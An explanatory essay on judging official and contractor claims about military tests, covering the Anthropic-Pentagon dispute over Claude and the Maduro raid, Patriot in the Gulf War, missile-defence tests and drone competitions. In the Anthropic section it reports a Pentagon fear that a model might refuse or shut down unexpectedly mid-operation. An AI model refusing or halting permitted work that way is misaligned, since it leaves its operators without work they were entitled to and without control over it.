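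Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why the argument weakens when the speaker may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose half the contractors never ran the trial and can't prove that they didn't. Contractors that scored 70 or more still publish, but those that scored 50 or 60 now keep quiet, and buyers can't tell them from firms without a score. A buyer's best estimate for a silent firm rises from 50 to about 66. CENTCOM claimed to have no evidence when it said it had "no way of knowing" about the al-Qaim strike. If the command really kept no record of AI's role in selecting its targets, its failure to produce one is no sign of guilt, though a legislator might reasonably ask why it kept none.

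Legitimate secrecy also weakens the argument. An official who must refuse every question about AI in operations will refuse whether the answer is flattering or damaging, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1. The 52% for "won't comment" in the table above assumes that the command is free to talk. Outsiders can check whether officials apply such a rule consistently. If officials credit AI by name after a successful strike but plead secrecy after a bad one, secrecy is a poor explanation for their silence.

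### The question about the Venezuela raid

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of a question that someone at Anthropic reportedly asked afterwards.

The accounts first appeared side by side in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), dated 13 February. Two sources told the outlet that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. A senior administration official added that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, nor had it done so with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

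A fuller version followed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A senior official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive and raised the matter "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because people were shot in the raid. The official's account contains two claims and invites a third:

1. Someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid.
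2. The question expressed disapproval.
3. Anthropic might therefore interfere with the military's use of Claude in future.

Everyone involved had something to gain. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to allow "all lawful purposes", and punishing Anthropic would warn the other three. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a source who said that senior defence officials had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight". That source was also anonymous, so readers cannot check what the source stood to gain.

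Anthropic wanted to stay in the military's classified systems without losing its reputation for caution, and some of its engineers were reportedly uneasy about working with the Pentagon. The contract was a modest incentive, worth up to $200 million to a company with $14 billion in annual revenue. Being blacklisted would cost far more, so Anthropic had a strong reason to deny any suggestion that it was disloyal. Palantir had reason to show the Pentagon its loyalty, but it had also built Claude into its own products and stood to lose from a rupture.

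The Pentagon's version seems to come from a single witness. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Palantir and Anthropic held a regular check-in soon after the raid. A senior Palantir executive "gathered" from it that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. An official gave Fox News the same account, adding that the executive had been "alarmed". Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who was negotiating with Anthropic, repeated the story on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026). All of these accounts appear to rest on one executive's impression of one conversation. Anthropic's denials, from a spokesperson and from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably also depend on one employee's memory.

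In *The Wall Street Journal*'s milder version, relayed by Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used the model. The newspaper attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", who may or may not be a separate source. The questioner's rank also varies between accounts. This version refers to an "employee", the Pentagon's account to an "executive", and a later Pentagon memo to "Anthropic leadership".

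Someone at Anthropic probably did ask Palantir about the raid. The company's denial makes an exception for routine technical discussions, and a check-in with Palantir could easily count as one. A company certain that nobody had mentioned the raid would more likely have denied it outright, although a careful press office might add the exception because it can't vouch for every conversation. Amodei made a similar exception when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the matter in person. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Amodei denied raising concerns, or even broaching the topic with Palantir "beyond standard operating conversations". Fortune reports that Anthropic has described the inquiry as routine.

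It is much less clear whether the question expressed disapproval. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Rita Lin, the judge in one of the two cases, reviewed the evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael had told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an operation. This appears to be the same conversation. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else.

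A government defending itself in court had a strong reason to produce any note or email in which Anthropic objected to the raid. It produced none, which counts somewhat against the claim that Anthropic objected. This is only limited evidence, because the Pentagon may never have had more than the Palantir executive's word, and some details of the raid may be classified. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to its tools being used in that situation. But Amodei had a contract to save, and his assurance doesn't establish what a colleague had said to Palantir weeks earlier.

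In court, officials struggled to defend the suggestion that Anthropic might interfere. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

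Michael's memo of 2 March called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is also hard to reconcile with the memo's alarm. He wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment while serving as its negotiator, although Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

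The Pentagon's fear can be read more charitably. On the podcast Michael worried that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. A refusal like that could happen without anyone at Anthropic meaning harm, and the Pentagon did depend heavily on Claude. A senior official conceded to Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. That concession weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position, so it is more believable than the complaints that came with it.

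Anthropic also made a statement that could hurt its reputation. It told the court that its ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was purely contractual, that it had no technical means to enforce the ban, and that it could not directly see how the military used Claude. The admission helped its lawsuit but was awkward for a company that sells itself on safety.

The courts have split on the wider dispute. Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law and rejected the retaliation claim, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". On 13 October, Anthropic asked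 the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Both rulings concern whether the government acted lawfully, so neither is good evidence of what an Anthropic employee said to Palantir in January.

Claude's part in the raid is uncertain, and Axios could not confirm what it did. Albergotti argues that it played no meaningful role and reports, based on conversations with people at Palantir, that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of the company's custom applications. Palantir's staff would naturally emphasize the rest of the application.

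An outsider can fairly write that someone at Anthropic probably asked Palantir about the raid, and that a Palantir executive reportedly took the question as disapproval. The public evidence doesn't show whether the executive was right. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use in question.

### Does a motive prove anything?

One objection is that a speaker's incentives don't prove whether a statement is true. People with strong motives to lie often tell the truth, and an innocent ministry has as much reason to deny an accusation as a guilty one.

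The objection is correct, and Bayes' rule already allows for it. A motive to deny makes a guilty speaker more likely to deny, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. At 1 the denial is worthless, and the outsider's estimate returns to 30%. The motive alone can't raise it above 30%, because a denial is evidence of guilt only if guilty speakers deny more often than innocent ones. That can happen, for instance if innocent officials tend to ignore wild accusations, but someone has to argue for it in the particular case. "They would say that, wouldn't they" is a reason to set a denial aside and look for other evidence.

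The raid dispute also shows why a motive can't refute a claim. The Pentagon had a motive to say that Anthropic's question expressed disapproval, and Anthropic had a motive to deny it. If a motive were enough to make a statement false, both statements would be false, but one of them must be true. Notes from the check-in, or a public account from either person in the conversation, would be better evidence than any further study of who gains.

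## What past missile-defence claims teach about test results

Missile defence is a good subject for learning to weigh test results, because the basic question is simple (did the interceptor destroy its target?) and auditors have since examined several of the official answers. Most of those audits came from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Its staff could read classified records that outsiders can't. This section examines three disputes: the Patriot missile's record in the 1991 Gulf War, an interceptor test in 1984 and a sensor test in 1997. In each, officials or contractors claimed too much or disclosed too little, and their accusers also made mistakes.

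### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

The US Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, about 80 Iraqi missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. They were Scuds that Iraqi engineers had altered to fly further, and they tended to break up as they fell, so the warhead arrived with a trail of debris. Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of the missiles. One engagement includes every attempt to stop a single Scud, and the batteries usually fired more than one interceptor at each.

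The Army kept lowering its success figures for the Patriot missile for more than a year after the Gulf War. The dates and numbers below come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) and the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

| When | Official figure | What it counted |
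|---|---|---|
| During the war | 100% | Scuds destroyed |
| March 1991 | 96% | Scuds intercepted, 45 out of 47 |
| May 1991 | 69% | Successful engagements |
| April 1992 | 59% | Successful engagements, after a second study |
| April 1992 | 52% | Warheads destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |

The last three figures, 59%, 52% and 25%, all come from the same study, so an official could choose any of them without misquoting it. The 59% includes four "mission kills", in which the Army believed Patriot had knocked a warhead off course or weakened its explosion. Israel counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, so some of the disagreement between the two countries was about what "success" meant.

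The dispute over Patriot's performance was mostly about evidence. Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders might cause malfunctions. The Army therefore had to reconstruct each engagement from operators' reports, a few printouts and whatever people found on the ground.

The operators' reports were unreliable because a Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with metal pellets, so an explosion did not prove that the Scud was destroyed. The system's computer logged a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded close to where the computer expected the Scud to be. According to the Army, it would do so even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Operators also saw explosions in the sky that looked like hits. At least 45% of the 158 interceptors went after debris or false targets.

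The ground evidence was worse. Richard Davis, who led GAO's work on the Army, examined the two documents behind the claim of about 70% and told a House hearing that neither supported it (Davis 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). One was a spreadsheet that an officer compiled from telephone calls to keep track of events. In several cases, it showed units destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told GAO that he had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

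The other was a draft report by a single engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the impact sites days or weeks after the impacts, by which time troops had often filled the craters and removed the debris. The draft covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. The draft also counted a warhead as destroyed in the air by Patriot unless someone found warhead damage on the ground, although some units had never looked for any.

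Suppose scorers count a Patriot kill wherever nobody reports damage from a Scud. If Patriots miss all ten Scuds fired at a region, and soldiers search only six of the impact sites and report damage at each, the scorers will record four kills, a 40% success rate. Searching fewer sites would raise the rate further.

Duds caused a similar problem. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud that failed to explode properly, the Army treated the dud as crucial evidence of a kill. But the House committee noted that some Scuds broke up and landed without exploding properly even though no Patriot had engaged them. In the previous section's terms, the likelihood ratio for a dud is therefore closer to 1 than the Army assumed.

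GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed the second study, concentrating on the 25% of engagements that the Army scored as kills with high confidence. It found strong evidence of kills in about 9% of all engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Strong evidence was, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply amid debris. For the other 16%, the Army had little more than radar data placing the Patriot near the Scud and the absence of any report of damage. The Patriot office's deputy manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant only that the scorers trusted these results more than the others.

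The 9% is the share of engagements for which good evidence of a kill survived. The auditors' main conclusion was that nobody had collected the data needed to work out a success rate. The House committee went further and wrote that "a strong case can be made" that Patriots hit only 9% of the warheads they engaged, though it conceded that the true figure might be higher. Counting every undocumented engagement as a miss is as mistaken as the Army's practice of claiming hits without good evidence.

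The cause is clear in one engagement, in which a Scud destroyed a US barracks at Dhahran after the local Patriot battery failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the computer ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. Two weeks before the strike, Israel had sent the Army data showing a loss of accuracy, collected by recorders attached to a few of its own Patriot units.

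The early claims were wrong, but most of the people who made them probably believed them. The House committee thought many, including the president and General Norman Schwarzkopf, did not know the claims were false. They were repeating reports that began with a misleading symbol on an operator's screen.

### What television footage could prove

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used television footage that the Army had ignored in its scoring. Crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from their hotels. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, Postol (1992) told the April hearing that the intercept rate could be "much lower than 10 percent, possibly even zero".

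Television footage seems too crude to show whether a Patriot destroyed a Scud. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so a Scud falling at 2,100 metres a second moves about 70 metres between frames, while Patriot's pellets are likely to destroy a warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified against Theodore Postol's method of judging intercepts from this footage, pointed out that even a perfect intercept would look like an explosion behind the Scud.

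The method that Postol worked out with an MIT colleague, George Lewis, avoids the problem by measuring only large misses. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, explain it in steps:

1. The Patriot's fireball stops almost at once in the air, so it gives a fixed point to measure from.
2. In the first frame that shows the fireball, measure the gap between it and the Scud.
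3. Divide that gap by the distance the Scud moves from one frame to the next. Call the result N.
4. The Scud can have moved by at most one frame's worth since the explosion. When the Patriot exploded, the Scud was therefore at least N − 1 frames' worth of movement away.

They called an attempt a clear miss only if N was about 3 or more. At a typical height, that means a miss of at least 2 × 70 = 140 metres. In one attempt over Riyadh, N was about 9, so the Patriot missed by at least 560 metres. If the explosion is on or near the Scud's path, an awkward camera angle shrinks both distances on the screen by the same factor, so N doesn't change.

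The method can't distinguish a hit from a near miss. Where the fireball hid the Scud, Lewis and Postol instead looked for a warhead emerging from it and a flash on the ground. They found a few probable hits but no clear case of a destroyed warhead.

Frank Horton, a Republican congressman, asked GAO whether the videos could conclusively prove that Patriot had hit no Scuds at all. Postol had not claimed that, since he counted two hits and a possible third. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) answered that the videos were not reliable for counting hits or misses. It cited experts in universities, industry and the Army, who objected to the slow frame rate, the lack of depth and the possibility that broadcasters had spliced different engagements together. But GAO did not do a technical review of the videos, so its letter only summarizes expert opinion, some of it from people with a stake in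 Patriot.

Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on an American Physical Society panel, examined the objections more closely and found most of them weak. Such footage can't measure a miss distance to within a few metres, but a miss of several hundred metres is recognisable without that precision. They also found a contradiction between Lewis and Postol's results and the Army's that doesn't depend on statistics. Lewis and Postol eventually scored 29 engagements and counted 28 failures, while the Army counted only 18 failures in the whole war. The two counts could not both be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that Lewis and Postol did not score.

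The contradiction remains under a much stricter standard, counting only the 19 failures with a flash on the ground or extensive damage. That is still one more failure than the Army's claim allows. The Army could argue that two of the 19 were Scuds it had scored as knocked off course, but Patriot would then have had to succeed in at least 24 of the other 25 engagements.

Postol's first statistical argument was weaker than the later comparison of failure counts because it assumed that the filmed interception attempts were a random sample. He told the hearing that if Patriot stopped 80% of Scuds, the odds against seeing 25 misses and one hit were more than 60,000 to 1. But crews filmed what they could see from where they were, and cloud hid the sky for much of the war.

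Some doubt remains about the video work. Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the method without analysing the tapes, and one of them, O'Dean Judd, had reservations about whether the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. The obvious next step was to compare the videos with the Army's classified scores for each Scud. The American Physical Society offered to do this in 1994, but the Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little.

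Israel's evidence is useful because much of it did not come from the US Army. Israeli forces searched impact sites soon after each attack. The Independent reported that Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said there was no evidence of more than one successful intercept. His remark is most useful for judging the engagements in Israel, of which there were about 16. Together with the videos and the audits, the Israeli evidence supports the conclusion that Patriot destroyed few Scud warheads and possibly none, though nobody can give an exact rate.

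### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In 1983 and 1984, the Army ran four tests, called the Homing Overlay Experiment, of an interceptor meant to destroy a ballistic missile in flight by colliding with it. The first three missed, and the Army reported that the fourth had succeeded.

Nine years later, *The New York Times* reported that officials had rigged the fourth test, citing unnamed former Reagan administration officials and scientists on the project. They said the aim was to make the Soviet Union waste money countering American missile defences, but that the false information had also reached Congress and helped win funding. "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions," one scientist said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*.

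GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of this story. The Pentagon had a plan to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon never told Congress about it.

The evidence did not support the central accusation. The Pentagon had dropped the deception plan before the third test. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target, which may have contributed to the rumour, but GAO found that it had not interfered with the interceptor. Data from the fourth test were consistent with a collision, and GAO concluded that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. Records also showed that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, not by a beacon on the target.

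A reader who learned of the plan in 1993 had good reason to become more suspicious of the fourth test, because people who had prepared to fake one result might well have faked another. But the collision data were much more direct evidence about that test than the plan was. GAO was working from the programme's own records ten years after the test, though, so its finding depends on the programme not having falsified them.

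GAO also found that the testers had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see and that the Pentagon had not told Congress, which the accusers had not emphasised. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the experiment.

That verdict is fair to the engineers, since early trials often start with an easy target, but it is less satisfactory for a legislator deciding whether to pay for a missile shield. The test showed that the interceptor could find and hit a target with an enhanced infrared signal, but not whether it could find an ordinary warhead. A legislator who heard only about the hit would not have known to ask about that.

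### The 1997 sensor flight test

An interceptor in space has to tell the warhead from any decoys flying with it. In June 1997 Boeing tested a sensor for this job by flying it past a mock warhead and several decoys, without trying to hit any of them. Boeing's subcontractor TRW later ran the recorded infrared signals through its software, which compared each object's signal with a set of expected signals and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

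Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, had accused the company of misleading the government before the 1997 test. In February 1996 she told TRW that a planned addition to the software did not work and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. She later also alleged that TRW had misrepresented the 1997 test. Both Schwartz and TRW stood to gain financially, but she also had inside knowledge of the software.

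Postol learned of her claims and wrote to the White House in May 2000. He alleged that the contractors and the programme office had tampered with the data to hide that simple decoys could defeat the system.

GAO published two reviews in February 2002 under the same main title. One of them, *Missile Defense* (2002), dealt with Schwartz's allegations and set out what the contractors had put in writing and when.

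| Date | What was new in writing |
|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | The software had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| 22 August 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent", but it had run too warm, had a noisy power supply and had often detected objects that weren't there |
| 11 December 1997 | The sensor was less likely to detect a target than expected, and the software had sharply raised the rank of one object near the end |
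| 1 April 1998 | TRW's result used only about a third of the signals collected |

GAO asked Boeing how a sensor with these problems could be "excellent". Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data at such temperatures. That may be true, but most readers would assume a different standard. Boeing had set numerical requirements for the test but, because of the sensor's known problems, decided beforehand not to judge it by most of them.

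The missing two-thirds of the data mattered more. TRW said that its early software couldn't process the whole set, and that most of the excluded signals came from a period when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. Both reasons are plausible. TRW also had to leave out the matching part of the expected signals, suspicious as that sounds, because the software compares them with the measured signals moment by moment.

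The exclusion of the last few seconds of data is harder to explain. Schwartz alleged that TRW had dropped them because the software was choosing a decoy. An outside review team said TRW had stopped using the data when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the exclusion started several seconds earlier. Boeing told GAO that the images had begun to blur. The April 1998 document added a few of the missing seconds, during which one decoy rose in the rankings while the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine whether the rest of the excluded data would have changed the result.

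Two groups had checked the software before GAO arrived, but neither check was conclusive. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the programme office with oversight, ran 48 simulations and did not use the flight data. The software passed 45, but the threats were simple and Nichols had given it exact descriptions of how the warhead and decoys would look. The Phase One Engineering Team, which came from federally funded research centres, did use flight data and got essentially the same result as TRW. But it used the same third of the signals, after Boeing and TRW had processed them.

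The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews when it decided in 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. TRW, the engineering team and the Justice Department all depended on the contractors' processing of the same recording, so they were not three independent sources about the flight test. An error in that processing could have misled all of them.

GAO concluded that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the test's main results and limitations to the programme office. Officials told GAO they had heard about all the problems orally in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversation. The office did not pass the information to the rest of the Pentagon because it considered the contract its own responsibility. "Disclosed" here means only that one office knew, which doesn't help a member of Congress who had read only that the test was a success.

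GAO's second *Missile Defense* report (2002), the companion review, examined Postol's allegations and found that nobody had independently verified the claim that the software could pick out the warhead. This is a serious gap, but not evidence of tampering. Postol had also alleged that the programme cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide the sensor's weakness. Officials told GAO they cut it because an independent panel had advised them that hitting a target was hard enough without decoys. After a long argument, the programme manager kept just one, a large balloon. Whatever the motive, using fewer decoys made later hits easier than they would have been under the original plan.

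In December 2005 the analyst who had led the technical work on GAO's review of Schwartz's claims complained about the review to Howard Berman, one of the two members of Congress who had requested it. Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up test data, but the published review addressed whether the contractors had disclosed the key results. The analyst said that GAO's lawyers had pushed to change the question, that the team had found evidence of false claims, and that the conversation in August 1997 had probably never happened.

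The complaint about the question is the strongest, because anyone can check it against the published review. GAO's finding on disclosure doesn't settle whether the contractors falsified data, since a company can disclose a problem to its customer and still describe the test misleadingly. The claim about the August conversation is weaker. The analyst pointed to the lack of records and to dates that didn't fit. These are reasons to give the conversation little weight, but they don't prove that someone invented it. By the analyst's own account, GAO's internal reviews found a procedural lapse in how GAO had told Berman about the new question, and the head of GAO decided that the report needed no correction.

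An outsider can fairly write that TRW's software ranked the mock warhead first on the part of the data TRW reported, and that nobody has shown publicly how the software would have performed on the full data.

### Four faults to check for

The same faults turn up across these disputes. A reader with a new test result can ask about each of them.

| Fault | How it misleads | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
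| Nobody recorded the data | Scorers fill the gaps with assumptions | How many runs have complete recordings, and who holds them |
| Generous scoring | Weak evidence, or none, counts as success | The scoring rule, its date, and the evidence for each success |
| Undisclosed conditions | A real success looks harder than it was | Any help the target or the testers gave the system, and what it knew in advance |
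| Reliance on the contractor's analysis | Several reviews repeat one party's choices | Who processed the raw data, and what they left out |

A programme that chooses its scoring rule after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it passes, so it matters when the rule was set. Boeing set its requirements aside before the flight, which is better than doing so afterwards. It also helps to ask for the result under the strictest reasonable rule, which for Patriot would have lowered the official figure from 59% to 25%.

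Excluding the manufacturer from the analysis would shut out engineers who often understand the system best. During the Gulf War, Raytheon, which made Patriot, helped the Army rewrite the software very quickly. Sullivan and colleagues accept that such people must take part, but argue that the programme office and the manufacturer should never be the only ones to study how a new weapon performed. They also suggest sending technical staff into combat with new systems, whose only job would be to collect and preserve data.

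Claims about other weapons used in the same war as Patriot had similar problems. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) reviewed the air campaign, including the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs. It found that many manufacturers' and Pentagon claims about such weapons were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable".

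## Judging test claims about autonomous systems today

In September 2026 Perennial Autonomy, a Californian company, won the long-range half of a Pentagon drone competition. According to the press release quoted in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026), the company's drones "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions" and delivered "precise, autonomous engagement when it counted". These claims may be true, but a reader can't tell from them how many attacks the drones made, how many missed, or what the pilots were doing at the time.

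Seven questions would fill most of the gaps in a claim like this one.

1. How many trials were there, including the ones the speaker left out?
2. Who chose the conditions, operated the system and scored the results? If the maker did all three, the trial was a demonstration.
3. What counted as success? Reaching the area, hitting the target and destroying it are three different results.
4. How often did a person step in? If a pilot rescued 10 missions out of 50, a company can still report 50 successes, but the software managed only 40 by itself.
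5. Were jamming, decoys and civilians present?
6. Which version of the software ran?
7. Has anyone published the failures?

The people who scored the Patriot missile's performance in 1991 often had to guess because the batteries didn't routinely record data. A company testing a modern drone usually has logs and video of every flight, so "we don't know" is a less plausible reply now than it was then.

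### How many successes are enough

Suppose a drone succeeds in ten trials out of ten. A drone that works only 74% of the time would also do this about once in every 20 attempts, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore take ten straight successes as support for a reliability of at least 74%, at 95% one-sided confidence. For any number of trials *n* without a failure, the formula is:

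lowest reliability supported = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all successful | Lowest reliability supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Any failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. At 95% confidence, nine successes in ten trials support a claim of only about 61% reliability. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one.

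In September 2023 Anduril, an American defence company, tested its Altius-700M armed drone in Utah. Defense Daily's *Anduril Touts Success Of New Loitering Munition In Live Tests* reports the company's claim of direct hits across six missions, three with inert munitions and three with live ones. That is a good result for a first full live-fire test, and by itself it supports a reliability of about 61%.

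Critics can also read too much into a few tests. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Virtus, a strike drone made by the German start-up Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that crashes are a normal part of development. The four misses show that the drone wasn't ready, since one that was 90% reliable in those conditions would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing every time. But they don't rule out a workable design, because a drone that hits half the time would still miss four times in a row in about 6% of cases.

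These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the buyer cares about. Ten flights at the same target on the same calm afternoon are closer to one trial than to ten. They also apply only to what the testers measured. Tests on a range with no civilian vehicles can't show whether a weapon would attack one. To support a claim that it attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the civilian vehicles it meets, testers would have to present it with 299 and see it attack none of them.

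A correct count can still mislead if the maker chooses which trials to report. A system that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of four successes in a row. If its maker does ten runs of four trials each, the chance that at least one run is perfect is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. The maker can then release genuine video of only that run. This is why the total number of trials comes first on the list.

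### Why an update can void earlier results

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. When engineers change one part of a program, other parts may behave differently. The problem is worse with a retrained neural network, because nobody can list all the ways its behaviour has changed. A model retrained to recognise tanks in snow might start mistaking lorries for tanks in the desert, and its makers would find out only if they ran the desert tests again.

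Some test results still apply after a system is updated. A new map display, for example, shouldn't affect how long the motor lasts. Outsiders can ask what changed and which of the old tests the developer repeated afterwards. Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing when an autonomous weapon changes after its first operational test, so there should be an answer for American weapons.

An aircraft's name may reveal very little about its software. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a flight in which Anduril's uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A, ran one company's autonomy software and then switched to another's before landing. If that aircraft later performs well in an exercise, a statement that "the YFQ-44A succeeded" will not identify which company's software was responsible.

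Frequent updates also create a subtler selection problem. A developer may fix something after each failure and restart the count, arguing that the old failures belong to an old version. This is often fair. But suppose the fixes do nothing and the system stays at 80% reliability. It will still produce ten straight successes after about 42 trials on average, and the developer can then announce that the latest version has a perfect record. An outsider who sees the results for all versions can check whether failures became rarer or the developer just waited for a good streak.

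### The Drone Dominance "Gauntlets"

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is spending about $1 billion on cheap attack drones and picks suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. These competitions are more open than most military trials because the programme publishes a leaderboard and names the companies that didn't win, but the scores are easy to misread.

In the first Gauntlet, in February and March 2026, soldiers with two hours' training flew drones from 26 companies at Fort Benning in Georgia. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, they flew two kinds of mission, one against stationary targets on open ground as far as 6.6 miles away and the other in a crowded, built-up area at distances of no more than 1.2 miles. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* adds that some missions required flying one room deep into a building, and that pine trees interfered with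 radio signals, which the organisers hadn't planned but found useful. Companies could also bring armed drones for a live-warhead test, but their own pilots flew them.

The British firm Skycutter had the top score, 99.3 out of 100. The score combined results from the two missions with the soldiers' opinions of each drone and an estimate of how many the company could produce, so it was not a hit rate. Officials openly said on the programme's website that the leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). A capable drone could score poorly if it was hard to fly.

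Skycutter's win also wasn't a measure of autonomy. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that the company's drone can fly connected to a fibre-optic cable. The cable defeats jamming because the pilot's commands don't travel by radio, so the drone can do well without making any decisions itself. Inside Unmanned Systems identifies the winning entry as the cable version, though Skycutter also sells one that homes in on a target automatically.

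The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. *Gauntlet II*, Inside Unmanned Systems' account of the plans, describes a tougher design in which military operators would train for four days and then fly unscripted scenarios written by other service members. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which runs the programme, announced the results on social media, and Harper (2026) reports them in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies. All 11 platforms tested at long distance "made it to 15 km", whereas in the first Gauntlet "only 24% of drones managed to reach 10 km".

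The improvement may be smaller than it sounds, because the two halves of the comparison may count different things. A platform is a model of drone. If "made it" means that at least one drone of that model arrived, a mediocre model will pass if it flies often enough. For example, if every drone had a 24% chance of reaching 15 km and each model made 20 attempts, the chance that all 11 models would get there at least once is about 96%. If "drones" in the second half also means models, the comparison is fairer. DIU could settle this by publishing the number of attempts and arrivals.

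The second field was also stronger before the event began. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a qualifying round with 49 companies and 79 systems, most of which did not reach Fort Carson. The drones probably did improve in six months, since they had to fly 50 percent farther, but how much they improved is unknown.

The official count of 23 platforms seems to include one drone twice. Harper's lists contain 11 entries for long-range strike and 12 for close-quarters battle, for a total of 23, but Neros, the winner at close quarters, says it used the same drone in both. If so, dividing the sorties by 23 slightly understates the number of flights per model, but the double count matters little otherwise.

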